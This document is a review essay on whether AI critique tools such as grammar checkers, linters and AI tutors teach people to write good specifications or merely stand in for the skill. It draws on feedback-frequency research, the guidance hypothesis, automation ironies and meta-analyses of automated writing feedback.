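# Do AI critique tools teach people to specify things well, or replace the skill?

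## What it means to specify something well, and how learning it is measured

A specification states what a result must be like, precisely enough that someone else can produce or check it. Clients write specifications for software firms, teachers write them when they set assignments, and people write them when they leave standing instructions for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Many people now write with a critique tool, which is software that points out faults in a person's work and sometimes suggests corrections. Grammar and style checkers do this for prose, and linters do it for code. AI tutors do it for schoolwork and, more recently, for prompts, the written instructions that people give to language models.

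Text tends to improve while an AI critique tool is on, but that doesn't necessarily mean the writer has improved. Someone who has fixed hundreds of vague sentences flagged by a checker may write fewer of them with the checker off, or just as many, and the two outcomes can look identical while it is on.

### Requirements and their errors

A requirement is one condition within a specification, such as "the reply is shorter than 100 words". *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) takes two terms for faulty requirements from software engineering. An omission error is a necessary requirement that is missing. For example, a prompt that lacks "anonymize the data" may leave people identifiable in the output. A commission error is a stated requirement that is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent with the rest. For example, "delete harmful content", with no definition of harmful,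 may lead a model to treat posts about mental health or race as harmful. When Ma and colleagues marked prompts in their ROPE training trial, they gave credit for a requirement only if it was free of both errors.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, judges a specification as a whole by two properties. It is sound if it does not rule out correct results, and complete if it rules out incorrect ones. One way to score completeness is to change known right answers into wrong ones and count how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this two-line specification strong, but it omitted the requirement that the result include every shared element, so an empty result would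 always satisfy it.

A good specification doesn't have to state everything. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), using prompts that each stated only half of the requirements for the task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs. They did so far more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional ones, such as a warning about bad weather (22.9%). Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of them filled in the most, so current ones probably fill in more. However, when developers updated a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Performance also fell by up to 19% as prompts became more crowded with requirements.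 So the skill includes judging what the reader will get right without being told, which can differ from one reader to the next.

### Three kinds of fault in one instruction

Take a manager at a software company who sets up an AI agent to sort the support inbox and writes: "escalate urgent emails quickly".

Some of the problems are visible in the text alone. "Urgent" is undefined, "quickly" could mean a minute or a day, and "escalate" has no recipient. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) showed that a program can find much of this with little more than a list of suspect words. The program, Smella, searches requirements documents for phrases like "user friendly", "as far as possible" and "sufficient", most of them taken from an international standard on requirements writing. On average, 59% of its warnings were correct, and it caught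 82% of the instances present. Practitioners at one company judged 65% of a sample of 20 warnings relevant to their work. Some warnings were unnecessary because wording that puzzled an outsider was clear to people who knew the system.

Now suppose that the company has a written support policy. Emails that contain passwords must never leave the support team, and every sender of an escalated email must get an acknowledgement. The manager's four-word instruction mentions neither rule. These are gaps, and a critic can find them only by checking the instruction against the full requirements. Reference-based critique is critique by a tool that has the right answer and compares the person's work with it. Without such a reference, Femmer and colleagues consider it very difficult to decide whether a requirements document is complete. They expected that automatic checks would not be able to detect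 missing information about the subject matter unless somebody first formalised the subject. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a benchmark of language models as critics of requirements, makes a similar distinction in its survey of earlier work, between ambiguity, which is a property of a single requirement, and missing, redundant or conflicting requirements, which show up only in a set.

Student work has plenty of gaps like these. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026), students wrote plain-English prompts for small programs, and their most common errors included leaving out the type of value the function should return and the names of its arguments. One prompt that reads well enough asked for a program that "goes through an array and outputs amount of negative numbers". The researchers could mark the missing argument names as errors because the students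 had been looking at a diagram that included them.

There is no sharp border between bad wording and a gap. "Urgent" may be clear to the night shift but mean something else to the sales team, so the ambiguity appears only when readers with different knowledge compare their interpretations. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) describes a way to automate that comparison. Language models interpret the same requirement using the background knowledge of a novice, an intermediate and an expert, and the system flags the requirement if the interpretations differ. The best of four small models reached an average recall of 0.75.

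Suppose, finally, that the manager repairs all of this. The instruction now tells the agent to forward every email that reports an outage to the on-call engineer within ten minutes, to acknowledge it, and to hold back anything with a password in it. No checker finds a fault, and the instruction satisfies the policy. But the manager had been thinking of customers who were about to cancel their contracts. The text doesn't match what its author wants, and only the author can settle the mismatch. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean that the result should be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and neither the request nor any manual settles which. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) puts the same problem formally. The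 user has an intended specification, the agent infers another from the instruction and its surroundings, and alignment on the task is the distance between the two. That distance is hard to measure because the intended specification may exist only in the user's head, and perhaps not very firmly there.

A tool can still help the author settle it. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates test cases on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user to approve or reject each one. The equivalent for the manager would be a tool that shows a handful of real emails and asks which ones should go to the engineer, with the manager still supplying the answers.

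Experiments that score people against an expert's list can detect bad wording and gaps, but hardly ever mismatches. Ma and colleagues asked people to reproduce an existing application from examples of its behaviour. This gave the researchers a clear standard for marking, but it also meant that participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

### How the tools deliver critique

Writing-feedback systems compare a text with a model of good usage and mark where the two differ. According to Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, grammar-correction systems favour direct revisions, often with a click-to-fix button that a learner can press without considering the reason for the change. Other systems comment on content, such as how a pupil uses evidence in an essay.

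A linter checks program code against fixed rules without running it. For example, if a program defines a variable and never uses it, the linter prints a warning with a line number. The same code and rules always produce the same warnings. Smella is in effect a linter for requirements, and its idea of a "smell", a visible symptom of a possible defect, comes from work on code quality.

An AI tutor is a language model that talks with a learner about their attempt at a task. Its designers can give it a reference solution and instruct it not to reveal that solution to the learner. The tutor can then comment on gaps that a linter could never find. The quality of its comments depends on the reference and the model.

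Within any of these families, the software can do three things with a fault it finds. It can name the fault, for example by noting that "urgent" is undefined. It can hint at the repair, perhaps by asking how a new colleague would tell an urgent email from an ordinary one. Or it can correct the text, replacing "urgent emails" with "emails that report an outage". Language teachers have long made these distinctions. Marlowe and Asaba, in *Student Perceptions of Written Corrective Feedback in an Online Environment*, give the example of underlining a word and noting "verb form", which marks an error without correcting it. Coyne and colleagues class "change 'eat' to 'ate'" as a direct correction and "change 'eat' to the past tense" as a hint. The categories can be hard to tell apart. Two experienced annotators agreed in 62% of cases at first and in 80% after discussing the guidelines. Teachers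 also seem to choose by the kind of error. In a study by Ferris, Hyland and Hyland that the same paper cites, they mostly corrected idiosyncratic errors directly (65.3% of the time) and mostly gave indirect feedback where a general rule applied (58.7%).

A tool can correct grammar without knowing what the writer wants, because the past tense of "eat" is "ate" whoever is writing. But only the manager can decide what "urgent" means in their inbox, so a tool that fills in the meaning is guessing. If the guess is wrong and the manager accepts it with a click, the instruction no longer looks vague, and nobody can tell from the text that it doesn't match what the manager meant.

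### Four measurements

Pan and Bjork (2020) describe learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports retention and transfer. Retention means keeping a skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer means being able to apply it in situations other than the ones a person trained in. For a critique tool, transfer means that the user does better on a new task, not just on the draft the tool criticised.

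Researchers can look for improvement in the revised draft, a new task with the tool, a new task without it, or an unaided task after a delay. The choice matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Anna, Boris and Carla each write a specification that contains 10 faults. The tool can find six of them, all vague words, but not the other four, which are missing requirements. All three writers follow its advice.

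| Faults in | Anna | Boris | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, before critique | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same draft, revised with the tool | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A new document, tool on | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A new document the next day, tool off | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| A new document a month later, tool off | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Anna has learned nothing. Boris has learned to avoid four of the six faults that the tool catches. While the tool is on, it removes his remaining two and all six of Anna's, so both hand in a document with 4 faults. The revised draft and the new task with the tool do not distinguish them because both measure aided performance, the quality of the work while the tool is available. An unaided test the next day distinguishes Boris from Anna, and the one a month later distinguishes him from Carla, who had learned the same habits but lost them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected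 motor learning principles*, which covers physiotherapy and medical training, notes that a test straight after practice may measure a temporary state, and that a rest of hours or days lets the temporary part wear off.

Many evaluations stop at the revised draft. *eRevise+RF* (2025) presents a feedback system for school essays and reports that pupils' use of evidence improved from one draft to the next, but this result does not cover their next essay. Studies of error feedback have found Anna's pattern in practice. Liu (2008), in *The Effects of Error Feedback in Second Language Writing*, found that direct feedback reduced students' errors in the immediate draft but did not improve their accuracy in a different paper. Truscott and Hsu (2008) reported similar results: students who rewrote corrected drafts made fewer grammar errors in the rewritten text, but the advantage did not carry over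 to a new piece of writing. Bruton (2009), in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*, criticized the design of that study, so its finding is less settled than it sounds.

Even Boris's 6 does not prove that the tool taught him anything, since people also get better by writing. Random assignment addresses this by using chance to decide who gets the tool, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. An effect size (written *g*, *d* or SD) is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are within the groups. If one group averages 7 faults, the other 9, and the standard deviation is 4, the effect size is 0.5.

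Effect sizes are not always comparable. *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* (2026), a review of devices that correct musicians as they play, warns that a large immediate effect may reflect good real-time correction without any lasting change. An effect of 0.5 on work done with a tool measures something different from an effect of 0.5 a month after the tool is removed.

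### Performing and learning with AI

Psychologists have distinguished performance from learning for decades. Soderstrom and Bjork's review *Learning versus performance* (2015) traces the history of this distinction and concludes that what an instructor can observe during training is often an unreliable guide to long-term change. Two papers from 2026 apply the distinction to AI tools.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a protocol for fact-checking tools, which help people judge whether a claim is true. Participants first judge claims alone. Chance then assigns them to one of four activities: an AI that gives its verdict at once, an AI that shows evidence and asks for the person's own judgement before it reveals the verdict, practice without AI, or an unrelated task of the same length. Straight afterwards, chance decides whether each AI user has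 the tool for a further set of claims. A week or two later everyone judges new claims without the AI. The protocol yields two quantities:

- Epistemic transfer effect = average delayed score after practice with the tool, minus average delayed score after a comparison activity.
- Tool-removal cost = average score just after practice with the tool on, minus average score with it off.

In the invented table, Anna's new document has six fewer faults with the tool than without it, and Boris's has two fewer. These differences are rough estimates of the removal cost. The table can't show the transfer effect, because measuring that requires a comparison with people who spent the same time doing something else.

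The measured effect of practising with AI depends on what the comparison group did in the same time. Trattner imagines delayed accuracy of 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice, with a removal cost of 20 percentage points. The AI users have gained 10 points compared with people who didn't practise, but nothing compared with people who practised without AI. In the second comparison, Trattner calls the extra accuracy they have while using the tool "verification on loan". Both descriptions are correct. A large removal cost is compatible with either learning or losing a skill, so we can't tell from it alone which has happened.

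Trattner illustrates the difficulties with a study of 552 American adults, 474 of whom returned after a median of eight days to judge sixteen new health claims. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). The data were also too imprecise to show that the groups were equivalent, which authors often confuse with finding no difference. When the AI was removed, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other, but the unaided claims always came last, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the change.

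The protocol can be applied to specification with little change. People would practise writing instructions for handling an inbox, with or without critique, and a week later write instructions for something else. Writing a rule about refund requests to the same company would test near transfer, while briefing an agent that books travel would test far transfer, or whether people still ask questions like "what counts as urgent?" in a less similar task.

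Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, is concerned with who gets measured. Fan writes *Y* for the immediate output and *K* for what a person can do unaided, tested with the tool removed and including retention and transfer. Learning is the change from *K₀* before a period of use to *K₁* after it:

Δ*K* = *K₁* − *K₀*

People who use AI to apply an ability they already have belong to the "stock", while people still acquiring the ability are in "formation". One person can be in both at once, as when an experienced programmer takes up an unfamiliar library. The large records of AI use, the biggest built from over four million conversations, come mostly from skilled work and show tasks and outputs, but they do not measure Δ*K*. Controlled experiments do measure it, but mostly among students and novices, and with at most about a thousand participants. Fan calls this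 mismatch the stock–formation gap, and claims only that existing measurement cannot determine whether AI erodes the formation of skill across a population.

Fan also separates the help a system offers from the thinking a person does. The help ranges from finished answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluation of the person's own attempt. One manager might respond to a hint about "urgent" by working out a definition, while another pastes the same hint into a chatbot and copies the reply. An experiment that randomises the hint measures the effect of offering it, averaged over both kinds of user. Of the experiments Fan reviews, three randomised the type of help and none randomised how the thinking was divided.

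Comparing aided and unaided work also requires the tasks to match. Fan reanalysed records that linked 181 university students' conversations with an AI assistant to their course grades. The students scored substantially higher on assignments, where they had AI, than on supervised exams, where they did not. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, and Fan does not attribute the gap to AI.

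## Why constant machine critique might teach a skill or take its place

Suppose 200 new support managers each write 20 practice instructions for an inbox agent. Half get a machine critique of every draft, and the other half only of every fourth draft. A week later, all of them write an instruction for a new task without the tool. Theories of learning and of automation make different predictions about which half will do better. Most of these theories are decades old, and the experiments behind them used arm movements and word lists more often than writing.

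### Practice with immediate feedback

In 1993 Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer proposed that people reach expert performance largely through deliberate practice, meaning exercises aimed at a particular weakness, with immediate feedback and repeated chances to correct it. Few people who write specifications get practice like this. A manager who writes "urgent" may not learn that the word was too vague until a customer complains weeks later, and even then may never connect the complaint with the wording. A critique tool can give feedback within seconds, 20 times in an afternoon.

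If this theory is right, managers who got a critique of every draft should do better than the others a week later, provided the new task calls for the same habits. But in deliberate practice, learners make their own corrections, so a manager who clicks "accept" on 20 critiques gets hardly any practice.

Schmidt and Bjork (1992) write in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* that instructors commonly believe faster, more accurate or more frequent feedback always helps people learn. They object that this belief rests on scores from practice sessions, which could not have shown the difference between Boris and Anna.

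### The guidance hypothesis

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter set out the guidance hypothesis in a 1984 review of research on how people learn movements. They proposed that frequent feedback guides learners to the right response during practice, but that learners come to rely on it and don't learn what they need to perform without it. The managers with constant critique would therefore write better drafts than the other group during practice, but worse ones a week later without the tool. This is a stronger prediction than that the tool teaches nothing, in which case the two groups would do equally well once it was off.

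In a 1988 report for the US Army, *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro explain that few studies had yet tested people with the feedback removed. In two that did, people who got feedback on 10% of their attempts did better on a later day than people who got it every time. But everyone received ten pieces of feedback, so the 10% groups had made about 100 attempts and the others only ten, and the extra practice could explain the result.

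Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) published the main experiment, and Schmidt and Shapiro describe the procedure. Seventy-two students each made 140 attempts to move a slide along a track in exactly one second, reversing direction twice. One group saw its timing on a graph after every attempt. The other three groups got the same information later, on a graph that plotted a whole set of attempts at once after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, depending on the group.

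During practice, the average bias (how far people ran consistently fast or slow) was 22 milliseconds with feedback after every attempt, and 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds with the longer waits. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed, and the students who had waited for 15 attempts at a time had the smallest bias. The scatter of people's attempts was similar in every group.

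Schmidt and Shapiro suspect that the students who had to wait for feedback learned to judge their own attempts. The 15-attempt group got more accurate during the two-day test, although nobody was correcting it. The groups used to feedback after every attempt or every five got worse, "as if they were drifting off target and did not know it", but this difference in trend fell just short of statistical significance. A writer with the equivalent ability would notice that "urgent" is vague before anyone pointed it out.

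Schmidt and Bjork report two more results that fit this pattern. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) gave one group feedback on every attempt. A second group got feedback on every attempt at first but on few by the end, so that half of its attempts received feedback overall. The groups did about equally well during practice, but the second group did better afterwards, even in a test that gave everyone feedback on every attempt. Schooler and Anderson (1990) found that less frequent feedback made people perform worse while practicing the programming language LISP but helped them retain more. Programming in LISP is the closest of all these tasks to writing a specification.

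### Attempts to find the effect again

Later research has given the hypothesis much less support, and even the Army project had a null result. Schmidt and Shapiro gave two groups of 16 students the same 102 attempts. One group got feedback on every attempt and the other on every third. The second group did slightly better after two days, but the difference was not significant. In *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, McKay (2020) compared constant and faded feedback in 72 people who putted golf balls from behind a screen, so that they couldn't see where the balls stopped. Feedback frequency had no significant effect on performance during practice, the next day, or with a more distant target.

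Two meta-analyses, which probably share many of their studies, reach similar results. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* followed a preregistered analysis plan and covered 37 studies with 1,145 people. The advantage of reduced feedback was 0.06 in immediate tests and 0.21 in delayed ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.47). In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) covered 61 papers and 2,228 people. They found no significant effect at any point and concluded that robust evidence on feedback frequency is lacking.

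The studies were too small for that result to be a refutation. They averaged about 30 people per comparison in the larger meta-analysis, but an experiment needs about 700 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21. Even the imagined trial with 200 managers would probably miss an effect that small.

In some experiments, though, more frequent feedback helped people learn. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) found that it helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating their arm joints, with sound as feedback. Those who heard it on every attempt retained the movement better than those who heard it on half. A balance experiment, *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, compared feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of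 attempts, and only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement. Perhaps people learning a simple movement have attention to spare for judging themselves, while people learning a complicated one need all the guidance they can get. If so, beginners at specification would probably benefit from frequent feedback, as the people on the ski simulator did.

The graph in the main experiment showed students how far off they were but left the correction to them. A critique tool that rewrites the sentence also makes the correction, so people could come to rely on it for more than any of these learners relied on their feedback.

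### Offloading and the supervisor's problem

Risko and Gilbert (2016) use "offloading" for physical actions that reduce the mental work a task demands, like writing a list instead of memorising it. Offloading doesn't depend on feedback affecting memory or attention. People weigh the effort of doing the work themselves against the effort of handing it over. According to Trattner's summary of the research, offloading saves time and effort, but access to outside help can also change how much people search, remember and reason for themselves. A manager who knows that a critique tool will catch vague words has little reason to reread for them.

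An experiment could separate this account from the guidance hypothesis by telling half of the managers at the start that they will do the last task without the tool. If managers choose to leave the checking to the software, those who are warned should do more of it themselves, and their performance should drop less when the tool is turned off. If frequent critique interferes with learning regardless of what people intend, the warning should make less difference.

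In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. But the routine work was also practice, so operators who already have the skill get fewer chances to maintain it before they have to step in. Trattner cites a study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014), in which rarely practised flying skills had degraded, especially cognitive ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. According to a later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, these ironies persist even though technology has become faster and more dependable.

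The comparison with writing is imperfect because people who use a critique tool still write the first draft. The tool takes over only the checking, so if Bainbridge's argument applies, they should get worse at finding faults before they get worse at drafting. The loss should also grow the longer they go without checking a document alone. A company could test this by having half of its experienced writers work without the tool one day a week for six months, then asking them all to find planted faults in a document.

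### How much help is best

Koedinger and Aleven's assistance dilemma (2007) is the question of how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding help. They raised it about Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student's work step by step. McLaren points out in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* that help keeps struggling students moving, but it can also replace the work they were supposed to learn from. In a study of young children assembling a puzzle, which VanLehn (2007) recounts, Wood and Middleton found the largest gains when tutors gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which the researchers called "disastrous".

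LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* proposes to settle the dispute by measuring the best level of help for a given goal and a given state of knowledge. This implies that managers who are beginners should gain more from constant critique, while those who already write fairly good instructions should gain more from occasional critique. But researchers can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the help was above or below the best level, so the idea is testable only if they name that level before they run the experiment.

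Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later performance. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment by Landauer and Bjork (1978) in which people learned names. When tests of the same name came back to back, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. With four or five other names between tests, they got about 43% during practice and 41% on the later test. Gaps that grew longer each time gave the best final score, 48%. Learners also can't easily tell which conditions are working, and in a study of keyboard training, trainees learned least from the schedules they liked most.

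Making practice harder doesn't help in itself, and some added tasks hurt both practice and retention. Schmidt and Bjork's explanation is that practice should exercise the mental processes people will need later, even if the conditions look different. McKay found support for this in a study of 128 people who threw darts with their weaker hand. Those who practised on one target were more accurate during practice, but those who rotated among three did better the next day on a target nobody had practised. This evidence is stronger than the feedback-frequency results, though throwing darts is still very different from writing prose.

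Someone writing alone has to find the faults in their own draft, so a useful difficulty would be to make the managers mark what they think is wrong before the tool shows its list. Just making them wait for the list shouldn't help much.

### What this implies for the design of a tool

Each of these theories points to a feature that researchers could vary while keeping the rest of the tool the same.

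| Feature | Comparison | Prediction for the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the fault | The tool marks faults at once, or only after writers have marked their own draft | Writers who searched first find more faults alone |
| Who repairs it | The tool rewrites the sentence, or names the fault and leaves the rewriting to the writer | Writers who made the repairs do better |
| How often critique comes | Every draft, or every fourth draft | Deliberate practice favours every draft; the guidance hypothesis favours every fourth |
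| Whether it fades | Critiques spread evenly, or frequent at first and then rare, with the same total | Writers whose critique faded do better |

Some evidence on finding faults comes from students who review each other's work. Yu and Schunn (2023), in *Understanding the what and when of peer feedback benefits for performance*, analysed records of 20,879 students in 243 courses. Giving feedback was more closely tied to improvement in later assignments than receiving it. Both benefits shrank as the next assignment became less similar, but the benefit of giving shrank less. Yu and Schunn did not randomly assign students to write long comments, so part of the link may arise because keener students both write more and improve more. Still, the result suggests an exercise that few writing tools offer, in which the software shows users a flawed specification and asks them to critique it.

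In motor learning, the equivalent of searching first is guessing one's own error before seeing the result. An earlier study found that people who did this stayed accurate without feedback. When Schmidt and Shapiro tried it with 64 students, guessing made no significant difference in a test ten minutes later, although they report some support for the idea across their experiments.

Yu and Schunn cite earlier work in which students learned more consistently when they acted on comments than when they only received them, especially when the comments included explanations or the repairs were more complex than fixing typos. Replacing "urgent" with a suggested phrase is closer to fixing a typo. Working out which emails can't wait until morning is a complex repair, and the manager learns something about the inbox by doing it.

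It is harder to say how often tools should give critique, because some attempts to replicate the guidance hypothesis have failed. One compromise is to let users decide when to ask for critique, but the evidence for giving learners such choices is also weak. McKay combined 56 experiments in which learners controlled some part of their practice and found an average benefit of 0.43. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the benefit to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

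A test of fading needs to compare groups that get the same total number of critiques, because the faded groups in both Winstein and Schmidt's study and the golf experiment also got half as much feedback. A linter gives fewer warnings as a writer improves, but a page without warnings still shows the writer that the tool found nothing to fix. A writer who learns to wait for that signal still depends on it after the warnings stop, so real fading requires leaving some drafts unchecked.

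### The argument that replacement is harmless

People who use a calculator for every long division probably get worse at long division, and hardly anyone minds. Critique tools may be similar. A writer who no longer notices vague words has lost little if software always notices them, and can spend the time deciding what the result should be. A test taken without the tool would then measure a skill that nobody needs. This argument assumes that the tool will always be available, that it catches the faults that matter, and that its user can tell when it is wrong.

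A tool is most likely to be available for catching bad wording, because a checker with a list of suspect phrases can run on any laptop. Even so, people give plenty of instructions aloud, and a manager who asks a colleague to "deal with the urgent ones" gets no warning. Tools can check for gaps less often, because they need a reference, such as the company's support policy, and somebody had to write that policy with no earlier document to compare it with. So even if most staff can do without the skill, the people who write the references can't. For mismatches, the author has to supply the standard however many tools are running.

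How much a tool catches also depends on the kind of fault. Smella already caught most of the bad phrasing it was built to find, and current language models may well do better. A language model can also use general knowledge to guess common omissions, such as the special care needed for emails with passwords. It can't guess a rule that exists only in one company's policy, and it may find nothing wrong with a clear instruction that isn't what the manager meant.

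Gaps and mismatches would exist without the tool, so poor coverage does no harm in itself. The harm would come from writers relying on the tool for checks it can't do. A writer who sees no warnings may stop rereading, and then miss faults that rereading would have caught. Researchers can test this with the tool still on by giving a random half of a group a wording checker and counting the missing requirements in everyone's documents. If the writers with the checker leave out more requirements, replacement is already doing harm, and a count of the checker's warnings would not show it.

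Calculator users can often notice a wrong answer by making a rough estimate. Someone who types an extra zero can see that 48 × 21 isn't 10,080, but only because they have kept some arithmetic, which is Bainbridge's point about operators. Writers can often judge comments on wording just as easily. If a checker flags a term that the whole team understands, the manager can ignore it. Comments about gaps are harder to judge. To reject an unnecessary requirement, or to notice that the tool has missed a necessary one, the manager has to know the subject and think through cases, which is most of the skill that the tool was supposed to replace. Research on fact-checking gives some reason for concern. Trattner cites an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024) in which imperfect guidance from a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

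A mismatch is even harder to detect, because the manager can tell that a plausible rewrite is wrong only by comparing it with an intention that may still be half-formed. The argument from calculators therefore works reasonably well for vague words and for gaps covered by a good reference that someone keeps up to date. It doesn't work for deciding what one wants, because a person using a calculator already knows which sum to enter.

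## Automated writing feedback and its effect on later writing

Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026), in *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, combined 33 studies of automated feedback on essays by secondary-school and university students, published between 2011 and 2024. The tools ranged from spelling and grammar checkers to ChatGPT. Students who used one ended up writing better than the comparison groups, with an average effect size of 0.36.

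Scherer and colleagues then analyzed surface features, such as grammar and spelling, separately from deeper ones, such as structure, content and coherence. They also distinguished tests at the end of the feedback period from later follow-ups.

| Effect size | End of the feedback period | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deeper features | 0.31 | 0.54 |

When the feedback period ended, students had improved equally in grammar and structure. The contrast between the two comes entirely from the follow-ups. Taken at face value, those results mean that students lost what the tools had taught them about grammar, as Carla lost her habits in the invented example, but kept what they had learned about structure. That would be good news for specification, which depends much more on completeness than on spelling.

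### How far to trust the follow-up figures

Few studies of automated writing feedback test students again after a delay. In *Automated feedback and writing*, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2023) collected 84 effect sizes from 20 studies with 2,828 learners, only 18 of which came from delayed tests. Those 18 effect sizes averaged 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.95, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Because effect sizes from the same study are not independent, the 18 carried about as much information as six or seven separate studies, judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical test.

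Scherer and colleagues had 33 studies, but they divided the later tests between surface and deeper features, so each follow-up figure is probably based on only a few studies. One unusual study could change either figure substantially.

The rise from 0.31 to 0.54 is also suspicious. Writers may keep improving after the feedback stops, but the follow-up average includes only the studies that ran a second test, so the table's two columns may describe different students. Those studies may also have had longer courses or better teaching from the start. It seems safer to conclude that no one has shown that structural gains fade than to conclude that they grow after writers stop using the tool.

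Scherer and colleagues also compared tools and found significant effects for Grammarly and Pigai, a Chinese essay-marking service, but not for ChatGPT. The differences between the tools were not significant, so this is not evidence that ChatGPT teaches less. Studies published by 2024 also tested much weaker models than today's. An earlier meta-analysis of second-language writers by Ngo, Chen and Lai (2022) found no such benefit from Pigai, so the ranking seems to depend on which studies are included.

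### Revised drafts and new tasks

Fleckenstein and colleagues also coded whether each effect size came from a revised draft or a new task. The average effect was a nonsignificant 0.27 for revised drafts and a significant 0.65 for new tasks. This surprised them, and they took it as a sign that automated feedback helps people learn to write rather than just perform better in the moment.

That conclusion is stronger than the data justify, because the difference between 0.27 and 0.65 was not significant (p = 0.19). The difference may also reflect how long students used the tools, which ranged from 50 minutes to a semester. The average effect was 0.66 when students had more than two sessions and 0.18 when they had two or fewer. A researcher who has students for an hour can easily ask for a revision, but one who has them for a semester is more likely to set a new essay at the end.

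Results also varied widely between studies. The average effect was 0.55, but Fleckenstein and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another study could be anywhere from −1.02 to 2.12. Scherer and colleagues, who also included more recent studies, describe the transfer of learning to new writing tasks as small.

### A national exam in Brazil

*Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) reports a large trial that measured work students did without the tool. The trial included 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year students preparing for ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. In the ENEM essay, students argue a position on a social issue and propose a policy to address it.

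The researchers randomly assigned 55 schools to a fully automated feedback system, 55 to a version that added human graders, and 68 to neither. Students with access wrote five practice essays on the platform. In both versions, the software immediately pointed out spelling mistakes and informal language and placed the essay on a five-level quality bar. The fully automated version also gave a predicted score and comments selected from a standard set. In the other version, a human grader sent a score and individual comments about three days later.

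Both versions raised essay scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policy. That figure combines scores from the official exam and a separate essay with the same structure. The gain closed about 9% of the gap between public and private schools. It is much smaller than the averages in the meta-analyses, but raising scores across whole schools on an essay like this one is harder than raising them on a classroom exercise.

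Scores rose most for the policy proposal, by 0.14 to 0.16, although the software's instant comments were about spelling and register, and adding human graders made hardly any difference. Scores for syntax, which covers formal written language and the logical connections between parts of the essay, rose by 0.06 to 0.07, and scores for analytical skills rose by at most 0.06.

So the largest gain may have come from something other than the software's comments. Students with either version wrote about 1.5 more practice essays than the comparison group, which wrote 4.9, and discussed roughly 35% more essays individually with their teachers. Because the comparison schools did not get the same extra practice and discussion, the trial measures the effect of adopting such a system and cannot isolate what students learn from the critique. Ferman and colleagues think it more likely that teachers supplied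 what the software lacked than that the software would have worked without them.

The researchers also tested narrative writing, where better spelling should help as much as it does in an argument, and found no significant change. Some of the 0.06 improvement in syntax may have carried over to this genre, which students had not practised, but an effect that small would be hard to detect.

### First drafts in American middle schools

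Another way to test for learning is to score each first draft before the student gets feedback. Palermo and Wilson (2020), in *Implementing Automated Writing Evaluation in Different Instructional Contexts*, did this over eight weeks in 14 teachers' classes. The students wrote essays in NC Write, a program that scores six traits, marks spelling and grammar errors, and suggests improvements. Some teachers used it alongside ordinary writing lessons, while others also taught explicit strategies for planning and drafting. First drafts improved from essay to essay at similar rates in both groups.

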